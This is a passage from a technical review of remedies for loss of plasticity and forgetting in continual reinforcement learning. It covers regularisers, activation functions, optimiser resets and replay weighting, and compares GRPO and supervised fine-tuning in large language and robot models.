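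*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* introduced L2 Init and tested it on five series of image tasks. It was among the three best methods on all five. Ordinary weight decay prevented loss of plasticity on tasks with shuffled pixels or new pairs of photograph classes, but did poorly on tasks with random labels. Both penalties kept the weights small, while L2 Init also kept the feature rank higher. Continual backpropagation and CReLU networks learned well on several of these series despite large weights, so small weights aren't always necessary.

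The specific initial values mattered. The method worked much less well when the researchers drew new random targets for the penalty at every step. These changing targets give the weights no fixed values to stay near, and on average they pull the weights towards zero.

L2 Init has the same form as EWC, which pulls weights towards their values at the end of earlier tasks, but nearly the opposite purpose. If a weight matters only for an old task, EWC holds it in place, while L2 Init gradually pulls it back towards its initial value, erasing what the network learned there. The L2 Init study did not measure forgetting.

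A variant of L2 Init sorts the weights in each layer by size before comparing them with the initial ones. If two weights started at 0.1 and 0.5 and have swapped values, L2 Init penalises both changes, but the variant penalises neither. This lets individual weights change more while keeping their overall distribution close to the initial one. Weight clipping is simpler and sets any weight that leaves a fixed range to the nearest limit of that range.

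### Spectral and orthogonality penalties

Limiting the size of the weights doesn't stop a layer from responding to only a few directions of its input. For example, a layer with two units whose incoming weights are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) has singular values of about 1.42 and 0.07, so it scales one direction of its input about 20 times as much as the perpendicular direction.

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value. In the example, this changes the singular values to 1 and 0.05. It limits how much the layer can amplify a signal, which helps against exploding gradients, but the ratio of 20 remains. Spectral regularisation uses a penalty instead of a strict limit:

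$$\sum_l\left(\sigma_{\max}(W_l)^k - 1\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}(W_l)$ is the largest singular value of layer $l$'s weight matrix, and $k$ controls how quickly the penalty grows. The full version also penalises the biases.

Parseval regularisation acts on all the singular values. In the form that Yuan and colleagues use, its penalty is

$$\lambda\,\|WW^{\top} - sI\|_F$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $s$ sets the scale, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero when the units' weight vectors are perpendicular and have the same length, $\sqrt{s}$. With $s = 1$, the two units in the example incur a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$, almost all of it because they point in nearly the same direction.

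Square weight matrices with perpendicular rows of length 1 preserve the length of any signal passing through them, so they neither shrink nor magnify the gradients. They also restrict which functions the network can represent. Klein and colleagues report that learned scaling can reduce this restriction.

Other methods act on the features instead of the weights. InFeR trains extra outputs to match fixed random targets, which forces the network to keep its features varied even when rewards are almost always zero. It improved learning in games with few rewards. Varied features, or a high feature rank, don't guarantee that a network can learn, so another method adjusts the rank to the difficulty of the task instead of always maximising it.

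### CReLU and other activation functions

CReLU, or concatenated ReLU, turns each pre-activation $z$ into two outputs:

$$\mathrm{CReLU}(z) = \left(\max(0, z),\ \max(0, -z)\right)$$

A pre-activation of $z = 3$ gives (3, 0), and $z = -3$ gives (0, 3). Unless $z$ is exactly zero, one of the two outputs is active and can pass a gradient to the incoming weights.

Abbas and colleagues gave Rainbow the CReLU activation function in their game-switching experiment. In all five games, the agent matched or improved on its earlier performance each time it returned. CReLU also prevented the decline across ten modes of Breakout. It made no significant difference in Space Invaders, where ordinary Rainbow had lost little performance.

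CReLU doubles the number of inputs to the next layer. The researchers therefore tested one version with about twice the usual number of weights and another with about half. Both kept their plasticity, so extra capacity doesn't explain the result. When Rainbow trained on a single game without interruption, CReLU and ReLU performed about equally well.

In the late visits to Alien, about half of the CReLU network's activations were nonzero, compared with almost none in ordinary Rainbow's hidden layers. CReLU guarantees this by design, so the figure alone isn't evidence of healthy learning. Better evidence is that the weights kept changing substantially and the loss grew less than with ReLU, although CReLU did not prevent forgetting.

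A CReLU pair can still lose its nonlinearity if $z$ is positive for every input, because one output is then linear and the other is always zero. In the L2 Init study, CReLU networks lost all their plasticity on a series that alternated between tasks with five image classes and tasks with one. Their weights had also grown very large.

A leaky ReLU also keeps gradients flowing, by multiplying negative inputs by a slope instead of setting them to zero. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, found that slopes of about 0.6 to 0.9 worked best on a series of image classes. With slopes near zero, about 45% of the units were effectively inactive. Slopes near 1 also did worse. The researchers link this to spikes in curvature, but a simpler explanation is that the function approaches a straight line.

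Another experiment multiplied all pre-activations by a constant for one pass through the data, to test how well networks recover from a disturbance. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which saturate at both ends, stayed saturated in about half of the runs, compared with about 13% for networks with leaky activation functions.

Based on these results, they proposed a smoothed leaky function with a random slope:

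$$f(z) = rz + (1-r)\,z\,\sigma(cz/p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $c/p$ sets how sharply the slope changes around zero, and the network draws $r$ from a fixed range on each pass. The slope is about $r$ for very negative inputs and about 1 for large positive ones. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all of training on five series of tasks like those in the L2 Init study.

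| Task series | ReLU | CReLU | Leaky ReLU | Random smooth leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 78.9 | 82.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| Digits with random labels | 20.0 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
| Photographs with random labels | 25.8 | 92.9 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Alternating five classes and one | 4.8 | 20.6 | 48.9 | 57.0 |
| Pairs of photograph classes | 73.7 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 86.2 |

Most of the gain came from using a leaky function at all, and the new function added little except on the alternating series.

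The ranking changed in reinforcement learning. Lillo and Cheney trained PPO on four simulated robots in turn, repeating the cycle three times. They scored each function by the agent's return near the end of the final cycle, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new function scored 0.39 and sigmoid came second with 0.33, though their confidence intervals overlapped. Sigmoid had done badly in the disturbance test, but its bounded outputs seem to have prevented the agent from diverging on one of the robots. Without a fresh agent for comparison, the score can't separate plasticity from general stability.

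Deep Fourier features replace each activation with a sine and a cosine. The squares of their slopes always sum to 1, so at least one can pass a gradient. Klein and colleagues conclude that the activation function can reduce loss of plasticity but isn't its root cause, because it has occurred with many different functions.

### Classifying values instead of predicting a number

Value-based agents can avoid the large gradients of a squared-error loss by treating value prediction as classification. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, or bins, and its estimate is their probability-weighted average.

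The two-hot method splits the target's probability between the two nearest bins. If the bins are 10 apart, a target of 13 puts 0.7 on the bin at 10 and 0.3 on the bin at 20. HL-Gauss instead spreads the target over several bins in a bell curve, so predictions in nearby bins count as partly right. C51 learns the whole distribution of possible returns over 51 bins.

All three use the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to a bin's logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it always lies between −1 and 1, however far the estimate is from the target. However, the researcher has to choose the range of the bins in advance, and the network can't represent values outside it.

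Klein and colleagues report that HL-Gauss, a classification loss, worked well with DQN and improved sample efficiency. But in Phoenix and Alien, ordinary squared error did much better than classification. With SAC agents, a method that predicts quantiles of the return outperformed HL-Gauss.

A categorical loss also isn't enough by itself to preserve plasticity. Rainbow learns a distribution of returns in the same way as C51, but it still lost plasticity when Abbas and colleagues switched it between games.

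### Resetting the optimiser's running averages

With the usual settings, a new gradient $g$ changes Adam's running averages of gradients, $m$, and of squared gradients, $v$, by

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the number of updates so far, the size of the next step is approximately

$$\eta\,\frac{m/(1-0.9^t)}{\sqrt{v/(1-0.999^t)}}$$

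The two divisors correct for both averages starting at zero. After many updates, the divisors are close to 1 and have almost no effect.

Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its square. With the default decay rates, a sudden large gradient $g$ makes $m$ about $0.1g$ and $v$ about $0.001g^2$, so the next step is about 3.2 times the learning rate. Adam-Rel resets the step count $t$ when the data change but keeps both averages. Adam's bias correction then divides $m$ by 0.1 and $v$ by 0.001, which brings the step back to about the learning rate.

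A stronger version clears $m$ and $v$ as well, usually whenever the target network changes. Klein and colleagues warn that, with on-policy agents, this may discard useful information that Adam-Rel would keep.

These changes address only sudden large steps. Lyle and colleagues found that clearing the averages at each target-network update did not by itself prevent loss of plasticity. Making $v$ adapt faster and reducing Adam's sensitivity to large gradients helped considerably on small problems, but some loss remained. Adam-Rel helped PPO only modestly in Tang and colleagues' Procgen tests.

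Sharpness-aware training, which computes two gradients per update, made an Atari agent's loss much flatter. Resets left the loss much sharper but still brought more reward, so sharpness can't be the only problem.

### Weighting recent experience more heavily

The replay buffer offers another place to intervene. To counter the shrinking share of new experience in a growing buffer, *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* proposes sample weight decay, which gives each transition a weight according to its age:

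$$w_i = \max\left(w_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{\text{age}_i}{T}\right)$$

The agent draws each transition with a probability proportional to its weight. If a buffer holds the last million transitions, $T$ is a million and $w_{\min}$ is 0.1, the newest 100,000 transitions make up about 19% of the training data, compared with 10% under uniform sampling.

The paper reports improvements of 13.7% to 30.1% with three kinds of agent, including Double DQN on Atari and SAC on simulated humanoids and dogs. On a running humanoid, the gain was largest at five updates per step, the highest replay ratio tested. The method also did better there than shrink and perturb, plasticity injection or ReGraMa, though combining it with shrink and perturb worked best.

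As a check, the researchers reversed the weighting so that older data counted for more. Performance fell below that of uniform sampling, and the gradients shrank. The direction of the weighting therefore matters, though not necessarily because it affects plasticity.

The method may also make an agent with several tasks forget earlier skills, because it reduces the share of the old data that protect them. The experiments used single tasks, so they couldn't detect such forgetting.

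### Which remedies work with PPO

Most of these remedies began in supervised learning or with off-policy agents. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested them with PPO, mainly on small mazes where the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Each experiment had ten rounds, with 100 mazes in the first. Later rounds shuffled the inputs, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old.

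PPO lost plasticity when the inputs were shuffled and when the mazes were replaced, even though the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones. When new mazes were added to the old ones instead, earlier training helped on the training mazes, but the agent did worse on unseen mazes than an agent restarted from scratch each round.

| Remedy | Result in the mazes |
|---|---|
| Plasticity injection | Worse than no remedy in all three cases |
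| Resetting the last layer | Did not solve the problem in any case |
| CReLU | Worked with replaced or added mazes, but not with shuffled inputs |
| ReDo | Some benefit overall, but worse than no remedy with added mazes |
| Layer normalisation | Worked on training mazes, but worse than no remedy on unseen mazes with shuffled inputs |
| Weight decay, L2 Init, shrink and perturb | Helped in all three cases |

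The best method overall combined layer normalisation with a soft version of shrink and perturb, which replaces a millionth of each weight with a new random value after every update. Without any training, about 37% of each original weight would remain after a million updates. Like L2 Init, soft shrink and perturb continually pulls the network back towards its initial state, so it doesn't require detecting when the task has changed.

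Results in CoinRun, a Procgen game, were largely similar. In Montezuma's Revenge, both L2 Init and soft shrink and perturb raised the reward of an agent with an exploration bonus across 20 runs. The researchers did not have enough computing power to test the other remedies there.

Larger weights and more dead units were correlated with a greater fall in reward. When Juliani and Ash analysed all their measurements together, dead units no longer helped to predict rewards on the training mazes, but only dead units predicted rewards on unseen mazes. These are correlations across methods, so they can't show what caused the decline.

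Plasticity injection did poorly, but the researchers applied it differently from the original Atari tests. They injected only the output layers, repeated this every round and merged the old weights each time. The maze and CoinRun results also come from only five runs per method, with settings tuned on the shuffled inputs. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a remedy for DQN will help PPO.

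### Do general regularisers beat specialised ones?

After reviewing about 50 methods, Klein and colleagues conclude that general techniques such as layer normalisation and spectral normalisation often match or beat methods designed to preserve plasticity. They recommend trying these two first and adding soft resets if necessary.

Many strong agents combine techniques. Of six combinations in the survey, four use layer normalisation, three use full resets of at least some layers and two use weight decay. BRO, for example, uses all three. Its value network also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and give gradients a direct path backwards. Such designs let much larger networks train stably.

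A method's popularity doesn't show that each of its components helps. General regularisers can also raise rewards for reasons unrelated to plasticity, such as better generalisation. Results vary by task and algorithm. Layer normalisation harmed agents on MetaWorld. ReDo helped DQN on Atari, but weight penalties did better with PPO. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict which remedy will suit a given task.

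Remedies are hard to compare partly because each study uses its own code, tasks and measurements. *Plasticine* makes fair comparisons easier by putting more than 13 remedies into a common framework. It tests them with C51 on Atari games, with PPO on a changing series of Procgen levels, and with PPO on series of robot tasks, such as standing, walking, running and trotting for a simulated dog. Yuan and colleagues show learning curves for one environment from each group but give no overall ranking, so it is not yet clear which remedy is best.

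### Learning from each step as it happens

A streaming agent updates its network from the latest transition alone and then discards it. Because it has no buffer or batch to average over, a single misleading error can badly damage the policy. Recent streaming agents limit this risk with normalisation and special optimisers. Klein and colleagues report that two of these agents performed about as well as standard agents on difficult tasks.

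One such optimiser, ObGD, limits the size of each update. It changes the weights $w$ by $\alpha\delta z$, where $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error and $z$ is a fading record of recent gradients. Before each update, it sets the step size to

$$\alpha \leftarrow \min\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta|, 1)\,\|z\|_1},\ \alpha\right)$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $z$. The absolute changes to all the weights therefore add up to at most $1/\kappa$, however large the error is.

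In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested whether streaming agents can adapt to sudden changes. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with ordinary PPO to walk to a goal, then switched to streaming. After 500,000 steps, they disabled one leg, made the floor slippery or moved the goals.

They compared ordinary Adam, ObGD and a version of ObGD that adapts its steps as Adam does. They also combined the adaptive version with either layer normalisation or continual backpropagation. Because the network used tanh units, they changed how continual backpropagation measures a unit's usefulness, replacing the size of its output $h$ with its slope, $1 - h^2$. A saturated unit with an output of 0.99 has a slope of only 0.02, so it becomes a candidate for replacement.

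Streaming raised the success rate by up to 90% over the original policy. The four best versions beat on-policy batch methods by an average of 60% in maximum success rate, but this measure records only an agent's peak and can miss later instability. Stability depended heavily on the choice of optimiser, while layer normalisation and continual backpropagation could speed up recovery. The version with layer normalisation also started from different pretrained weights, so the effect of layer normalisation is harder to isolate.

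Streaming was less reliable when a robot had to handle objects. It could work after careful tuning, but performance declined over time, and the robots recovered only partly in more complex settings. Vitchutripop and colleagues measured only adaptation to the new conditions, not whether a robot that had learned to walk with a disabled leg could still walk normally once the leg worked again. A streaming agent stores no experience it could use to practise the old skill.

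## Forgetting and plasticity in large pretrained models

Almost all the agents discussed so far started with random weights and learned everything they knew through reinforcement learning. Language models and many newer robot controllers are large networks that first learn from text, images or recordings of robots, and then improve at particular tasks through reinforcement learning. Most of what these networks could forget therefore comes from the earlier training, including abilities that the reinforcement learning never exercises.

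The usual algorithm also differs from DQN and SAC. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the correct answer's advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. GRPO doesn't bootstrap because it has no value network. Like PPO, it trains on the model's own recent output.

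The updates are also small. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that many were too small to change weights stored in a 16-bit format, which had made it look as if reinforcement learning changed only a few weights. With 32-bit weights, the models performed the same, but the changes were no longer sparse.

### Training on the model's own answers

The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers that people or other models have written. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights, on picking up a can in simulation. They trained with many settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested the language models on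 six unrelated benchmarks and the robot models on opening and closing drawers.

With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks barely changed as scores on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off after supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions.

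The best predictor of forgetting was how much the model's answers had changed on the new task, measured by the KL divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the model before and after fine-tuning. In a small image experiment, this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34%, or 58% with the Fisher weighting that EWC uses. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

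The image experiment also shows why reinforcement learning might keep a model close to where it started. A network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Suppose that for an image of an even digit it gives 4 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.2 and 0 a probability of 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 on odd digits. Reinforcement learning samples from these probabilities and strengthens the correct answers. If it scaled up the even digits by the same factor until they held all the probability, 4 would rise to 0.625, 8 to 0.25 and 0 to 0.125. Supervised training might instead use the label 0 for every even digit, which is also correct. The new probabilities would diverge from the old ones by 0.22 after scaling and by 2.30 with the supervised labels.

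Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the successful policy closest to the starting one. The proof measures closeness by averaging over the new policy's answers, as the example does, while the formula above averages over the old policy's. Both measures predicted forgetting well in the image experiment. Neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it.

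When the researchers designed supervised labels to stay as close as possible to the network's original answers, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So supervised learning doesn't have to cause more forgetting. Learning from wrong answers doesn't seem to explain why the two methods usually differ in forgetting either. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while one that used both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

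These experiments added only one new task at a time. The researchers say they can't explain why a larger change on the new task damages old abilities.

### Seven tasks in a row

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, tested a longer sequence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion weights that takes images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, its accuracy on each task had fallen from the peak for that task by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO.

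Supervised fine-tuning also damaged general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult questions, the model's score fell from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO left it at 48.3%. Supervised training on all seven tasks together lowered the score to 33.2%, so most of this damage didn't depend on learning the tasks in sequence.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was ten times that for GRPO, and GRPO learned less in some cases. On questions about medical images, GRPO finished at 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting can't explain this 21-point gap, because GRPO lost only about 16 points across all seven tasks combined.

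Lai and colleagues propose a different explanation from *RL's Razor*. GRPO doesn't update the model on questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, because when all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model towards the given answer on these questions. Skipping them would limit needless changes, but it also limits learning. A model that answers correctly 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of producing a correct answer in a group of eight. Schaul and colleagues described a similar problem in small agents, which learn least where they perform worst.

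One of their results fits this explanation poorly. When they removed the questions that the model couldn't yet answer, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those questions had mainly contributed harmful noise, removing them should have reduced forgetting.

They also removed GRPO's optional penalty for moving away from a reference model. Final accuracy hardly changed, so the penalty was not the main protection against forgetting. However, training became unstable on the later tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints.

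### Five newer and less familiar tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that such tests understate forgetting. The datasets that Lai and colleagues used were two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material during pretraining. Luo and colleagues chose five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025. In order, the tasks were answering questions about medical images, finding routes across a grid, solving geometry problems, reassembling pictures and reading financial charts.

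The experiments trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights. On the 4-billion-weight model, backward transfer works out at −28 points for supervised fine-tuning, −14 for GRPO and −18 for GSPO, a related algorithm with which the model learned the tasks better. Both reinforcement learning algorithms caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but still a lot.

More than half of GSPO's loss came from the route task, where accuracy fell from 86% just after training to 43% at the end. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so small drops in per-step accuracy had large effects. For example, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 82% of ten-step routes, but only 43% if its per-step accuracy fell to 92%.

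Older abilities suffered too. Across 11 benchmark scores, the model averaged 59.5 before training, 50.9 after GSPO and 44.9 after supervised fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues trace the forgetting to where GRPO's optional penalty applies. It keeps the model close to its previous answers on the current task, but nothing does the same for earlier tasks. They proved that if $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D$ the average divergence per token on an old task, the fall in reward on that task is at most

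$$B\sqrt{\frac{HD}{2}}$$

For answers of up to 200 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the fall in average reward to 0.1. But measuring $D$ requires data from the old task, which may no longer be available.

Their method, continual policy optimisation or CPO, uses the weights as a substitute. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most in each part of the network and adds them to a protected set $S$. On later tasks it adds the penalty

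$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}\left|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k\right|$$

where $\tilde\theta_k$ is the weight's value at the end of the previous task. This resembles EWC but needs no extra gradients to estimate importance. Marking the top 2.5% of weights after each task raised the 4-billion-weight model's final average from 55.9% with GSPO alone to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. Squaring the penalised changes, as EWC does, gave 57.4%. CPO learned the picture task less well at first, reaching 80% compared with GSPO's 88%, but it learned the others about as well or better.

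Luo and colleagues also say that the usual penalty on the current task doesn't reduce forgetting, but their results only partly support this. Adding the penalty to GRPO improved backward transfer from −14 to −8 on the 4-billion-parameter model and raised the final average. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it also reduced forgetting, but the final average fell because the model had learned less.

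### Do these results conflict?

In all three studies, models forgot more with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning. The studies disagree on whether models forget enough with reinforcement learning to matter, partly because the models had learned different amounts. The next table gives average accuracy across the tasks at three stages and the share of the improvement that remained at the end. "After learning" means the peak for Lai and colleagues and the score just after each task for Luo and colleagues, whose figures are for the 4-billion-weight model.

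| Study and method | Before | After learning | At the end | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, supervised | 49.5 | 64.4 | 54.0 | 30% |
| Lai and colleagues, GRPO | 49.5 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 82% |
| Luo and colleagues, supervised | 34.7 | 62.8 | 40.3 | 20% |
| Luo and colleagues, GRPO | 34.5 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 56% |
| Luo and colleagues, GSPO | 34.5 | 70.1 | 55.9 | 60% |
| Luo and colleagues, CPO | 34.5 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 93% |

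The model learned about twice as much from GRPO in the newer tasks, so it had more new learning to lose. It also kept a smaller share of what it learned. Newly acquired skills may be more fragile than those from pretraining. But Luo and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high for reinforcement learning, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

The newer results conflict with *RL's Razor* less than they seem to. Luo and colleagues describe that study as partly crediting the KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. They claimed that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model even without the penalty, and they tested this by adding one task to a pretrained model. The newer results cast more doubt on using that finding to predict forgetting, because a small change in the model on the current task may not indicate how much it damages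 performance on a very different old task.

### Robots that learn a series of tasks

Robot models that take images and written instructions and produce movements are called vision-language-action models. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained one with GRPO on three series of simulated tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made of two narrow matrices:

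$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a correction of rank 32, this means training about 262,000 numbers and leaving 16.8 million fixed.

The table shows the average success rate at the end of each series, as a percentage over three runs.

| Method | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9 | 55.6 | 83.0 |
| One task after another, no protection | 81.2 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
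| EWC | 66.1 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Extra weights for each task | 79.6 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| All tasks together | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Without protection against forgetting, the model lost at most about one point per task, and it improved at tasks outside the training series. EWC had little forgetting to prevent and mostly slowed new learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the stability to the combination of a large pretrained model, LoRA and training on the model's own actions, and report that removing any one of them significantly increased forgetting. LoRA may partly explain why their results look better than those of Luo and colleagues, who updated every weight.

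Results on real robots were very different. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations to train the robot model π0.5 on five one-arm tasks and, separately, five two-arm tasks, such as stacking objects and folding clothes. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100 by how much of the task the robot completed. Backward transfer was −81.0 with one arm and −68.6 with two.

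A replay buffer holding 2% of the demonstrations was enough to remove the forgetting. How often the model trained on old data also mattered, and backward transfer was still −21.1 when only 5% of batches came from the buffer. With good settings and the same amount of computation, replay outperformed training on all the tasks together.

Zhu and colleagues think simulated benchmarks underestimate forgetting because their tasks are too similar and may appear in the pretraining data. Some studies also scale the robot's actions using statistics from the whole series of tasks, including those the model hasn't reached yet. These are reasonable concerns, but the real-robot experiment used only supervised learning, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would cause as much forgetting. Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the environment would require both kinds of training on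 the same real tasks.

### Does a larger network keep its plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity in networks with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings. They trained the networks to predict the next token, without reinforcement learning. The networks trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times.

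After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the network on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and then discarded the copy. They measured the average prediction error over this training, so a network scored better if it learned faster.

At first, training on the other languages helped most of the networks learn Vietnamese, but eventually every network got worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest networks and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. If $P$ is the number of weights, the decline began after about

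$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a network therefore delays the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts that it would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens in a network with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion in one with 7 billion. These are large extrapolations from eight networks, two of which fit the curve poorly.

A larger network keeps its plasticity for longer, but size alone did not prevent the decline. Three of the smaller networks also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task were not necessary for the decline.

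The network was compared with itself after its first cycle. This shows that learning became less efficient, but not that a newly initialised network would have done better. The average error also depends on how well the network could predict Vietnamese before the test began, so part of the decline could reflect less useful knowledge from other languages.

As in small agents, the internal changes were inconsistent. In the network with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. But in the one with 12 million, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. Average weight size did not reliably track the decline either.

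### What the large-model experiments leave open

Several findings about forgetting in small agents also hold in large models. Training on tasks in sequence can erase skills that the network has the capacity to retain, replay can protect those skills, and weight penalties can slow new learning. The evidence on plasticity is much more limited because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied only next-token prediction, in networks far smaller than those in the reinforcement learning experiments.

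The robot results from Hu and colleagues are a rough test of plasticity under reinforcement learning. The method that added weights for each task showed no transfer between tasks, so it was much like training on each task from the original pretrained model. Training one model on all the tasks in turn gave slightly higher final scores, so that model probably hadn't lost much ability to learn. But these task series were short. Luo and colleagues also made only 2,700 updates in total to their 4-billion-weight model, while small agents often receive millions.

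A better test would compare a model already trained on a long series of reinforcement learning tasks with a fresh copy of the pretrained model, using the same new task for both. A randomly initialised model would be a poor baseline because it would almost never produce an answer that earned a reward.

None of these experiments tested resets or penalties on churn. A full reset would erase the pretraining, so it might be more practical to return only some weights to their pretrained values. The cycle between value and policy networks can't arise in the same form under GRPO, which has no value network. But an update for one prompt can still change the answers to others, and these studies did not test whether such changes gradually make a large model harder to train.
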